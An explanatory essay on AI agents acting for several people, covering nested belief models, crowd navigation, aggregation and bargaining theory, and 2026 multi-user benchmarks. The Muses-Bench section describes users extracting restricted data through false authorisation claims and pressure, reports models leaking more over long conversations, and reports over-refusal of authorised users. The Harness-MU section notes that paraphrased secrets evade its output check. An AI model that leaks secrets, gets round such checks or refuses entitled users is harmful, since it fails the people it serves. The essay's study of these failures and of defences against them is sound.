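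Even if an agent can infer each person's goal separately, it may have to consider the goals together to choose an action. *ProToM* (Bortoletto, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that watches people with different goals and suggests ways for one to help another, such as handing over a key. The program infers each person's goal by inverse planning. To evaluate a suggestion, it estimates how many steps the suggestion would save under every combination of goals. If each person has five possible goals, there are 25 combinations for two people and almost ten million for ten.

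Bortoletto and colleagues tested ProToM with 18 participants working in pairs. Every trial with ProToM succeeded, compared with 66% of trials with advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o's advice also made the pairs slower than they were with no adviser. The result favours explicit models of people over the language models of the time, but it is weak evidence about those of late 2026. The researchers chose GPT-4o partly because a stronger model, o3, took an average of 49 seconds at each step of the game, too long for people to wait.

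None of this settles how to weigh one person's goals against another's, which an assistance game with several people also has to do.

### Beliefs about beliefs

People choose their actions partly by predicting each other. Whether Ben starts his job may depend on whether he expects Ana to start hers, so an agent predicting Ben may need a nested model, one that includes Ben's model of Ana. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi developed the interactive POMDP for this purpose. It gives an agent beliefs about both the state of the environment and the models of other agents, which may include those agents' beliefs about others.

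They build these beliefs from the bottom up. At level 0, Ana's delegate has beliefs about the computer alone and treats the other delegates as noise. At level 1, it also has beliefs about level-0 versions of the others. For example, it might conclude that Ben's delegate thinks the computer is free and so will start a job. At level 2, it considers what a level-1 version of Ben's delegate believes about Ana's. It might now conclude that Ben's delegate expects Ana's to start first and so will wait.

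To predict a delegate at one level, the agent has to solve that delegate's planning problem, which means first solving the problems at the level below. If it considers M models at each level, the number of POMDPs it must solve for level *l* grows like Mˡ. With 10 models, that is about 10 at level 1, 100 at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3, and each POMDP may be very hard to solve. These figures are for one other agent. With more agents, the combinations of models multiply as combinations of goals do.

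Hoang and Low (2013), in *Interactive POMDP Lite*, distinguish three things that increase the computation needed: the number of things to have beliefs about, the growth in possible policies as plans get longer, and the nesting of beliefs, which makes the other two worse. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, reduce the first by tracking a random sample of beliefs at each level instead of all of them, but this doesn't reduce the number of policies.

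If agents can model each other's reasoning to unlimited depth, a computer can approach the best policy but never reach it. The agent would have to model another agent that is modelling it, including this calculation, and that circularity makes the problem impossible in the same way as the halting problem, which no program can solve in general. An agent that stops at a fixed level avoids this, but it may fail to predict someone who reasons one level further.

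Experiments suggest that an agent modelling people can often stop reasoning early. Camerer, Ho and Chong, in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, found that an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning fits the data from many games. In their model, a player with 0 steps chooses at random, and a player with more steps chooses the best response to players who take fewer. This scale starts lower than Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's, because a level-0 agent in an interactive POMDP already plans well against noise. One step is therefore closer to their level 0, and two steps to their level 1.

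In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) tested a similar idea in games that last several rounds. They had 394 students play 25 repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which each player gains in the short run by exploiting a partner, but both gain in the long run by cooperating. The students chose a strategy for each whole game and, in the first and last games, also reported what they expected others to choose. Gill and Rosokha classified a substantial fraction of the students as level 1 or level 2, with more at level 2 after practice. Their estimates didn't include higher levels, so the study doesn't show that people stop at level 2.

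The study also shows a weakness of inverse planning. Two students may both choose to exploit their partners every time, one because she expects the others to choose at random and the other because she expects them to exploit her. Gill and Rosokha could tell these students apart only because they had asked about beliefs. An agent that sees only actions might predict both students equally well until circumstances change, and then predict one of them incorrectly.

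These findings are about people in laboratory games. A delegate that predicts another delegate has less reason to stop at one or two levels of reasoning, because the other program may be able to carry out more.

### Simpler models of a group

An agent can save effort by inferring only the part of a person's plan that affects its own. Wang and colleagues did this with simulated cooks who share a kitchen and can't communicate. Their method, Bayesian Delegation, keeps a probability for each way of assigning the cooks to tasks. If two cooks have a tomato and a lettuce to chop, there are four assignments, two of which have them working together. Each cook updates the probabilities by inverse planning and acts on the most likely assignment. When the others seem to be doing something else, the cook predicts each one's movements with a simple model in which everyone else stands still, then plans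 around those movements. When another cook seems to be on the same task, it plans both cooks' actions as if a single planner controlled them, then carries out its own part.

Cooks that learned what the others were doing finished in an average of 35.3 steps in pairs and 34.5 in groups of three. Cooks that never updated their initial beliefs took 37.6 steps in pairs and 41.3 in groups of three, so a third cook slowed them down. Learning therefore mattered more in the larger group, although even with learning, the third cook saved less than one step.

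Wang and colleagues say that the method scales poorly because each cook has to work out a policy for every other cook as well as its own. The number of assignments also grows quickly. Ten cooks with 5 tasks have 9,765,625 combinations, the same number as ten people with 5 goals. They suggest that conventions could reduce the computation needed. The method also relies on all the cooks wanting the same meal, so they don't have the conflicts that Ana, Ben and Chi have.

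Larger groups become manageable when only the number of people taking each action matters, not who they are. Twenty people with 3 possible actions each can act in 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, different ways, but there are only 231 possible counts of how many people take each action. If people of different types affect the outcome differently, the agent has to count each type separately. With two types of ten people each, there are 66 possible counts for each type and 66 × 66 = 4,356 for both, still far fewer than 3.5 billion.

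Sonu, Chen and Doshi (2015), in *Individual Planning in Agent Populations*, applied this to an interactive POMDP in which police respond to protests at three sites. The outcome depends on how many peaceful and how many disruptive protesters are at each site. Their planner ignores information that doesn't matter for a particular decision, such as how many protesters move between two other sites. It also keeps separate beliefs about each protester, so its memory use grows linearly with the size of the crowd instead of exponentially. These methods, combined with sampling possible observations, let them plan with more than 1,000 protesters in about six hours. The best earlier result they knew of, which used no such structure, involved five agents in total.

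These savings depend on assumptions that may fail. Separate beliefs about protesters can't directly represent coordination among them, although Sonu and colleagues suggest adding a shared signal to the model. Counting also discards information that an agent needs to help particular people. For example, a count of three people who want the computer leaves out that Ben's and Chi's jobs fit together and Ana's fits with neither. If the model places a peaceful protester in the disruptive group, that person gets the response meant for the group.

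### Robots in crowds

A robot crossing a busy station has to predict the movements of many bystanders at once. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, studied a failure they call the "freezing robot" problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the robot's planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

A robot may reject every path even if its prediction for each pedestrian is reasonable. Suppose a path passes ten people, each with a 10% chance of being in the way when the robot arrives. If these chances are independent, the probability that the path is clear is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A robot that requires a 95% chance of a clear path will reject it, and in a dense crowd every other path may look just as bad. Looking further ahead makes this worse because predictions become less certain.

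People cross the same station without freezing because they make room for each other. A robot that predicts each pedestrian's path separately, as if its own movements made no difference, leaves this out. If people who would have been in the way step aside nine times out of ten, each pedestrian's chance of blocking the path falls from 10% to 1%, and the path is clear about 90% of the time. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds*, a later paper by Trautman and colleagues, describes a method called interacting Gaussian processes that predicts everybody's paths jointly, including the robot's. The method gives a higher probability to sets of paths on which the people and the robot cooperate to avoid collisions than to sets on which they collide.

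Predicting everyone's routes jointly again produces too many combinations to check. Ten pedestrians with 5 plausible routes each have almost ten million joint routes, not counting the robot's own choices, and the robot needs an answer in a fraction of a second. It therefore has to sample some of the combinations or improve on a first guess, without any guarantee of finding the best combination.

Counting on cooperation is also risky. Somebody looking at a phone may not step aside, so the robot has to detect this in time to stop. And a robot that correctly predicts that everyone will get out of its way can save its owner time by making bystanders walk further. Even an excellent model of the bystanders does not make the robot give weight to their inconvenience.

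Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) took a more cautious approach in *Frozone*. Their robot predicts where pedestrians will walk, identifies the zone where it could freeze or get in people's way, and steers around it, with a limit on how sharply it may turn. This requires less of the pedestrians, but it presumably works less well when the crowd fills the whole passage.

These methods date from 2010 to 2020, so they don't show how well robots handle crowds in 2026. Better sensors and larger training sets may have made predictions of individual pedestrians much more precise. But robots would still need to predict jointly, because where a pedestrian walks depends partly on what the robot does.

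## The view that one agent should serve everyone

A robot crossing a station has to predict the pedestrians because nobody directs them all. On the shared computer, a single coordinator could replace the delegates and decide which jobs run.

If Ana, Ben and Chi report honestly, the coordinator can find the best plan for them, which runs Ben's and Chi's jobs, and no delegate can spoil it by starting Ana's job first. The coordinator still needs models of people, but not nested models of rival agents. Planning for one agent is also easier than planning for several, though it is sometimes still very hard.

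A coordinator can also keep promises that delegates might break. If the same three jobs come up every day, the coordinator can run Ben's and Chi's on two days and Ana's on the third, for an average total of 13. Three delegates could agree to the same rota, but on Ana's day Ben's delegate would gain by starting early.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, suggest three shared AI products: an office assistant that a whole team controls, household robots that a family controls together, and a security system that several companies or nations share. They expect people to choose a shared system over separate ones only if it appeals to each of them, which depends on how it weighs their interests.

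### Adding up interests

The simplest method is a weighted sum. The coordinator multiplies each person's value for a plan by that person's weight, adds the results and picks the plan with the highest score. If Ben and Chi each have a weight of 1, the coordinator picks Ana's job once her weight exceeds 15/9, or about 1.67.

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives a reason to use this method. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would make one person better off without making somebody else worse off. As Critch and Russell present the theorem, if people agree about how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of their expected values, with fixed weights. Conversely, maximising a sum in which every weight is positive always gives a Pareto-optimal policy, because any change that helped one person and hurt nobody would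 raise the sum. A coordinator that always chooses a Pareto-optimal policy therefore acts as if it had weights, even if its designers never specified any.

The theorem assumes that people judge risky prospects by their expected value, so that a 50% chance of 8 is as good to Ben as a certain 4. It also assumes that the coordinator can choose between policies at random. Suppose two people face three plans, worth 9 and 0, 0 and 9, and 4 and 4 to them. Whatever the weights, one of the first two plans has a higher weighted total than the third. Yet without random choice the third plan is Pareto-optimal, because switching to either of the others hurts somebody. If the coordinator can toss a coin between the first two plans, each person expects 4.5, so the third plan is no longer Pareto-optimal and the theorem holds.

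Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. Running Ana's job is Pareto-optimal for the three users, and so is running Ben's and Chi's. A weighted sum also gives no credit for spreading benefits around. Fickinger and colleagues mention the alternative of making the worst-off person as well off as possible, but they use the plain sum in their own work. Every fixed plan for the shared computer leaves somebody with nothing, so following this alternative rule requires a lottery. If Ana's job runs with probability 7/16 and the other two run otherwise, Ana and Chi each expect about 3.9 and Ben expects 4.5. The expected total falls from 15 to about 12.4. The lottery is Pareto-optimal too, but at the weights that allow it, running Ana's job every time gives the same weighted sum, so a coordinator that prefers the lottery for its fairness can't justify that preference by the sum alone.

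### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Weights also have to convert everyone's values to a common scale. The values in Harsanyi's theorem represent a person's choices between risky prospects, and those choices don't fix a unit. If Ana measured her values in units a tenth the size, her job would be worth 90 instead of 9. She would make all the same choices, but an agent maximizing the unweighted sum would now run her job.

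Designers can impose a common scale. In an earlier paper on the same problem, Fickinger and colleagues assume that each person's values add up to 1 across all the options. On the shared computer, the decision then depends on which options the coordinator lists. Suppose it lists Ana's job, Ben's alone, Chi's alone, and Ben's and Chi's together. Ana assigns her full value of 1 to the plan that runs her job. Ben and Chi each split theirs equally between the two plans that run their own job, so running both jobs scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and ties with Ana's. If the coordinator leaves out the two plans that waste half the machine, running both jobs scores 2 and beats Ana's, although nobody's preferences have changed.

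Despite this difficulty, people judge every day that one person's broken leg matters more than another's missed bus. But a coordinator that adds up reports needs a scale for comparing them, and a designer who picks one has already partly decided how much each person's interests count.

### When people believe different things

Harsanyi's theorem fails when people disagree about the facts. Critch (2017) derived a replacement in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, and Critch and Russell illustrate it with an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

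If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. They would both prefer a policy that gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green, because each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from it. A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a sum with fixed weights can't follow this policy. It cuts the cake in half whatever the colour if the weights are roughly equal, and favours the same person every time if they are very unequal.

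To be Pareto-optimal by the owners' beliefs, the robot must judge each owner's prospects by that owner's beliefs and change the weight it gives each owner as it learns. Each new weight is proportional to the original weight multiplied by the probability the owner gave to what the robot has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, and cutting it in half scores 20. The calculation has the same form as Bayes' rule, but it changes how much each owner counts as well as what the robot expects.

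Small disagreements can have large effects over time. Suppose Ana thinks the shared computer has an 80% chance of getting through any given day without a fault, and Ben thinks 60%. After ten days without a fault, Ana's weight has grown by a factor of (0.8/0.6)¹⁰, or about 18, relative to Ben's. If they began with equal weights, she now has about 95% of the total.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built an agent that works this way and tested it on a grid representing a frozen lake. One owner wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed its moves would always succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed each move had a 20% chance of slipping. When moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row. When moves could slip,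 the agent's first move slipped, and the weight of the owner who had ruled out slipping fell permanently to zero.

An owner who is losing influence has a reason to leave. Desai and colleagues estimated what the losing owner would expect at each step by running 100 simulations based on that owner's beliefs. In the first test, the owner of goal 2 stayed hopeful until the agent turned away, when their expectations fell sharply. Critch and Russell accept that their result helps only if people still honour the arrangement after the agent has settled their bets.

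There is also reason to doubt that a coordinator should settle such bets at all. Alice and Bob both approve of the cake policy only because they hold beliefs that can't both be right. Whatever the colour, the policy produces a total value of 30, while cutting the cake in half produces 40. Critch and Russell assume that the owners already know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and they suggest studying ways to help people share information first. Sharing information seems the better first step for an office assistant, since few people would expect to lose their say in who uses a computer because they guessed wrong about its reliability.

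### Why people may mislead a coordinator

People may gain by giving a coordinator false reports. If Ana says her job is worth 16, the coordinator runs it alone, and the true total for the three users falls from 15 to 9. If Ben then claims 10, his job and Chi's total 17, so Ana has to claim more than 17. After a few more rounds, the coordinator can learn almost nothing from the reports.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that no clever choice of rules removes this problem in general. His theorem covers any procedure for making a collective decision, not only voting, as long as people may have any preferences. At least one of the following must be true:

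- One person dictates the outcome.
- The procedure allows only two outcomes.
- Somebody's best move can depend on what the others do.

Ana's situation fits the last description, because the number she should report depends on what Ben and Chi report.

Gibbard extended the theorem in 1978 to procedures that use chance. The ones that nobody can manipulate are random mixtures of procedures in which one person chooses and procedures limited to two outcomes. A coordinator could draw a name, run that person's job and use any remaining time for the others. Nobody gains by lying, but Ana's name is drawn a third of the time, so the expected total is (9 + 15 + 15)/3 = 13, which is 2 units less than it would be without the need to secure honest reports.

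The usual way to get around the theorem is to charge people. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, each person pays for the loss their participation causes the others. If Ana claims 16 and gets the machine, Ben and Chi lose 15, so she pays 15 for a job worth 9 to her. If everyone reports honestly, Ben's and Chi's jobs run. Ben pays 2, because the others would get 9 from Ana's job without him and get 7 from Chi's job with him. Chi pays 1 by the same reasoning. This works because the mechanism restricts preferences by requiring everyone to value money in the same simple way. Fickinger and colleagues leave payments out of their model and point out that willingness to pay is a poor guide to how much something matters when people have unequal wealth.

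### Learning from people's own work

Fickinger and colleagues looked for another way round Gibbard's theorem in the multi-principal assistance game, which extends the assistance game to several people with different goals. In the version they study most, each person first does some work that shows what they like, and the agent then acts to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards. The people no longer share the agent's goal, because each cares only about their own reward.

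People can mislead an agent through what they do as easily as through what they say. Suppose an agent sets an office's temperature to the average of what two people chose when they controlled it. Ana likes 20 degrees and Ben likes 24, so honest choices give 22. If Ben chooses 28 instead, the average is 24, which is what he wants. Fickinger and colleagues proved that, for a common learning method that matches averages in this way, a computer can find the most effective misleading demonstration in polynomial time, so the difficulty of the calculation offers no protection.

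Ben has to sit in a 28-degree room while he misleads the agent, which may deter him. Fickinger and colleagues weight the reward that people earn through their own work by β and the reward that the agent later brings them by 1. In the simplest case, each person makes one choice, the agent then makes one, and rewards are whole numbers from 0 to 10. A dishonest choice reduces the reward Ben earns himself by at least 1 and increases the reward the agent brings him by at most 10. If β is greater than 10, he therefore always loses more than he gains by lying, whatever the others do. His work then reveals what he likes best, without making anyone a dictator or limiting the choice to two outcomes. Fickinger and colleagues call such arrangements "collegial".

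The condition is very hard to meet. If rewards needn't be whole numbers, β must exceed the maximum reward divided by the smallest gap between anyone's best option and a worse one. With a maximum reward of 10 and a gap of 0.01, people's own work must count more than 1,000 times as much as the agent's. As the gap approaches zero, the required β grows without limit. In a test on a small grid, Fickinger and colleagues found that honesty became the better strategy when β was above 100.

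A smaller β still reduces the incentive to lie. Fickinger and colleagues calculated how often lying could benefit a voter when three people chose between three options. When votes had no consequences of their own, a third of the possible preferences gave a voter a reason to consider the others' votes before choosing. This fell to a ninth when a voter's own choice mattered as much as the group's (β = 1). They apply the same idea to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Pranksters taught it to make racist remarks in less than 24 hours. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences for the sender.

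The agent may also learn too little from honest behaviour. Suppose three options are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one person and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to another. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would choose it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore describe a procedure in which people take turns to choose and receive a reward for an option only the first time they pick it. People who prefer rewards sooner will work down their lists from best to worst, so the agent learns each person's whole ranking. It doesn't learn how much better one option is than the next, so in the worst case the best possible total exceeds the agent's expected total by a factor that grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of options.

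These results apply to a coordinator that learns from people who do most of the work themselves. The more work it takes over, the less their own work counts and the more they can gain by misleading it. On the shared computer, Ana loses nothing by typing "16", so β is 0.

### Language models as coordinators

All these models assume that the coordinator can carry out its rule. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether 26 language models can, using a benchmark of three tasks called Muses-Bench. They argue that developers train language models on conversations with a single user, so the models have no built-in way to keep several users' instructions, permissions and secrets apart.

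In the instruction-following task, 2 to 10 users with stated levels of authority make requests, some of which conflict. For example, a chief executive orders development to stop while an engineer asks to continue. In one part, the model lists the requests it should accept. In the other, it carries out requests whose results a program can check, such as writing a report of fewer than 100 words.

In the access-control test, the model guards restricted information and has a list of the people who may see it. Others try to get the information for up to ten rounds by falsely claiming authorisation, applying pressure or playing a role. The privacy score is the share of unauthorised users who get nothing, and the usefulness score is the share of authorised users who get what they asked for.

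To schedule a meeting, the model has to find a time that suits every required participant. People give their availability at the start in half of the 216 cases, and the model has to ask for it in the rest.

The table gives scores out of 100 for six of the models. The score for choosing requests falls if a model accepts a request it should refuse or refuses one it should accept.

| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Privacy | Usefulness | Meetings |
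|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

Nearly every model carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 91.2% for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, from 94.2% to 86.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 86% to 62% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Models also tended to leak more private information as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, so a single-question test would have missed most of its leaks.

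Models often protected secrets by refusing people who were entitled to see them. GPT-5.6 Sol leaked almost nothing but failed about 40% of authorised users, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 served nearly all of them and leaked far more. GLM-5.3 scored above 90 on both measures, so a model can protect secrets and still serve most authorised users.

Scheduling was the hardest task. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 80.1% of cases, and success fell as groups grew from 2 people towards 20. To find out why, Yang and colleagues gave four models the same calendars but had one simulated organiser answer for all the participants. Success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points, with GPT-5.2 going from 63% to 94% when availability was known from the start. These models could usually find a suitable time but had trouble keeping track of several people who each spoke for themselves. This weakens the argument that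 a coordinator benefits from holding all the information, because it must first collect that information and attribute it to the right people.

The absolute scores are less informative than the comparisons. Language models played the users in the access and scheduling tasks, and when Yang and colleagues had a weaker model play them, the scheduling success of three models fell by 3 to 28 points. The 26 models tested also don't include the strongest ones of December 2026, which may do better.

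Muses-Bench also fixes the order of authority in advance. In the first task, a senior user's request always overrides a junior user's conflicting request, however much the junior user would lose. A high score therefore shows that a model obeys the rule it is given, but not whether it can choose a good one. Yang and colleagues state that the hierarchy isn't a recommendation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.7 points lower when the prompt gave the highest authority to people with junior job titles, which suggests that it partly followed the titles instead of the stated hierarchy.

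### Enforcing the rules outside the model

Fan, Nie and Dai (2026) argue in *Harness-MU* that a language model shouldn't be responsible for enforcing permissions and authority. In their system, an ordinary program first records what each user may see. A planning step then uses these permissions and the users' authority to write separate guidance for each user. A separate copy of the model, called a worker, answers each person and sees only that person's conversation, so one user can't slip instructions into another user's conversation. Another ordinary program checks every reply. If a reply to an unauthorised user contains a protected piece of text, the program replaces the reply with a refusal.

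They tested Harness-MU with four models on the first two Muses-Bench tasks, but not on scheduling. The table shows the results without and with the system, converted to scores out of 100.

| Model | Privacy | Usefulness | Accuracy when users conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.6 → 100 | 59.7 → 98.9 | 87.0 → 97.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 100 → 100 | 71.5 → 99.2 | 85.1 → 95.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0 → 100 | 69.7 → 99.1 | 58.1 → 92.3 |
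| GPT-4.1 nano | 99.5 → 100 | 25.7 → 58.9 | 30.9 → 78.1 |

The perfect privacy scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the final check searches replies for the same protected text that the test uses to detect leaks. A reply that passes the check therefore can't count as a leak. If a model paraphrased a secret or spelled it backwards, neither the check nor the test would catch it. Before the final check, DeepSeek's privacy score was 93.2, barely above the 92.6 it scored without Harness-MU, so separate workers did little to stop that model from leaking.

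The gains in usefulness are more convincing because they can't have come from the final check, which never blocked a reply to an authorised user. They probably come from telling each worker plainly whether to grant or refuse the request. Most of the improvement under conflict also came before the final check, which in that task sends failed replies back for correction. GPT-4.1 nano had reached 71.6 before that check.

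Harness-MU needs more model calls and more text in total because every user has a worker. With DeepSeek, it still finished the access task in 11% less time, because the workers run in parallel on shorter conversations. Its design also shows that a coordinator can consist of many separate workers governed by one set of rules, rather than a single model that reads everything. These workers resemble delegates, but they don't bargain for their users.

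### Privacy, power and the choice of weights

A coordinator needs information about everyone, so one failure can expose everyone's information. Yang and colleagues recommend checking permissions outside the model and recording where each piece of information came from. A coordinator can also ask for less information. To plan the shared computer's day, it needs each job's running time and value but not its contents. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the coordinator's decisions also reveal information. If Ana honestly reports 9 and doesn't get the machine, she can infer that the other jobs were worth at least 9 together.

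Whoever controls a coordinator also has power over everyone who depends on it, and one mistake can harm them all. Critch and Russell's reply concerns nations and very powerful AI systems. If nations can't agree on what a shared system should do, each may build its own, and the resulting race would leave all of them less time to make their systems safe. Shared control might therefore be safer than rivalry. The argument is strongest for parties that could each build a system, since each can threaten to leave if the others treat it badly, and weaker for people who have no such alternative. The mathematics also leaves out any control the owners keep after they switch the system on, which would protect them if one of them tried to take it over.

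The question of who sets the weights remains. An employer that owns the coordinator might give managers a weight of 10 and everyone else a weight of 1, which would be consistent with Harsanyi's theorem. Yang and colleagues say that authority should come from an explicit policy that others can inspect, based on factors such as ownership, delegation and consent. They also say that users should be able to contest decisions, and warn that relying on seniority alone could strengthen existing inequalities of power.

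Defenders of a coordinator can reply that separate delegates don't avoid weights either. If people share the same beliefs, any Pareto-optimal bargain their delegates reach also maximises some weighted sum, with weights that reflect who had the better negotiator or could more easily wait. A coordinator's weights are at least numbers that others can dispute, provided the owner publishes them. Dee, whom the coordinator doesn't serve, still has no weight unless somebody gives her one.

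## The view that each person should have a separate agent

When a single agent coordinates for several people, its owner decides how much each person's interests count. If each person has a separate agent, nobody has to choose those weights, and what each person gets depends on what the other people's agents will agree to.

Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, describes such a delegate as a "fiduciary extension of yourself", meaning it has a duty to put its user first. Ana's delegate never has to weigh her job against Ben's, whereas a coordinator has to turn somebody down when requests conflict. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, treat loyalty as depending on who controls the agent. They expect agents run by the dominant internet companies to deepen surveillance and make switching to a rival harder, so they want users to control their own.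 Having a single user isn't enough to make an agent loyal, because a shop's assistant could serve one customer and still steer them towards the shop's most profitable goods.

A delegate can also keep a person's information private. Ana's delegate might tell the others that her job needs 6 units without revealing that the job analyses her medical records. If somebody breaks into a delegate, they learn about only one person.

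Each delegate needs a detailed model of only one person, so it doesn't have to track every combination of people's goals. It can ask the other delegates what their users want, but it still has to reason about them. According to *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), a capable delegate's tasks include working out the other side's incentives, protecting private information, and judging when to concede.

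Krier's main argument draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that no central planner can gather what people know about their own circumstances, because much of it shows only in their choices. A delegate might learn that its user tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays, or would share a car if it added less than ten minutes to the journey. Krier combines this with the economist Ronald Coase's idea that, if bargaining cost nothing, a polluter and its neighbours could agree on a payment that left both better off than either a ban or unlimited pollution. People rarely make such deals because it takes too much effort to find everyone affected, negotiate and enforce the result. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on digital markets, predicts that AI agents will greatly reduce these costs.

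### Bargaining over the shared computer

Suppose everyone knows that Ana's job will run first unless the delegates make a deal. Without a deal, Ana gets 9 and Ben and Chi get 0. Running Ben's and Chi's jobs instead would raise the total from 9 to 15, a surplus of 6, but Ana would agree only if the others paid her at least 9. Neither could afford this alone, since Ben's job is worth 8 and Chi's 7, so all three delegates have to agree at once. If they split the surplus equally, each user gains 2.

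| | Ana | Ben | Chi | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a deal, Ana's job runs | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Value of the jobs under the deal | 0 | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Payments | +11 | −6 | −5 | 0 |
| Result of the deal | 11 | 2 | 2 | 15 |

The mathematician John Nash proposed a general rule for such problems in 1950. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises the product of everyone's gains over the fallback, which is what each person would get without a deal. Here the gains must add up to 6. Gains of 2, 2 and 2 have a product of 8, compared with 6 for gains of 3, 2 and 1, and 4 for gains of 4, 1 and 1.

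Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. It wastes nothing, treats people in identical positions identically, doesn't depend on the units in which people measure value, and makes the same choice if some rejected options disappear. The third condition avoids a problem that a coordinator faces when it adds up values. If Ana switched to smaller units, every product would grow by the same factor, so the same deal would still have the largest product.

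However, the result depends heavily on the fallback. Suppose that without a deal, each delegate is equally likely to move first. Ana's job then runs a third of the time and Ben's and Chi's jobs run the other two thirds, so Ana, Ben and Chi expect 3, 5.3 and 4.7, for a total of 13. A deal to run Ben's and Chi's jobs now creates a surplus of only 2. Ana ends up with about 3.7 instead of 11, although her job is worth as much as before. If the delegates disagree about who would move first, they may not reach a deal.

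The users must also be able to pay each other, and they must keep their promises. Without payments, Ana can never get more than 9, so she has no reason to give up her place. If Ben could run his job and then refuse to pay, Ana's delegate would do better to start her job immediately. Krier suggests keeping records of each agent's reputation and using automated escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have done their part.

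Nash's solution also assumes that the delegates know what each job is worth. If Ben's delegate claims that Ben's job is worth 5 instead of 8, the surplus appears to be 3 and each user appears to gain 1. Ben then pays 4, so he gains 4 instead of 2. But if Chi's delegate also claims 4 instead of 7, the two jobs seem to be worth no more than Ana's, so there is no deal and Ben and Chi get nothing. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this problem can't be fully solved. When a buyer and a seller each hide what an item is worth to them, and it isn't certain in advance that they should trade, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile sale unless an outsider adds money.

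Dee has no delegate, so the calculation leaves out her loss of 7. The deal gains the users 6 and leaves the four people 1 worse off in total. A delegate would change the result. If Dee had a right to quiet, the users would have to pay her at least 7 to run two jobs, which is more than they gain, so they would run only Ana's. If she had no such right, she could pay the users slightly more than 6 to run only Ana's job, and she would still lose less than 7. The same job runs either way, as Coase's argument predicts, but Dee pays for quiet only if she has no right to it. Somebody has to settle her rights before the bargaining starts.

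### Buying and selling for people

In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic tested delegates with real belongings. The company recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a $100 budget. Its model Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, then acted for them in an online marketplace without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and 46% of the participants surveyed said they would pay for such a service.

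Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, but people exchanged goods based on only one. In two versions, it randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large given the median price of $12. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

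The participants didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic controlled for the higher asking prices of sellers who did so. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, so the agents faced little deliberate exploitation. The interviews took less than ten minutes, and one agent bought its user a snowboard the user already owned.

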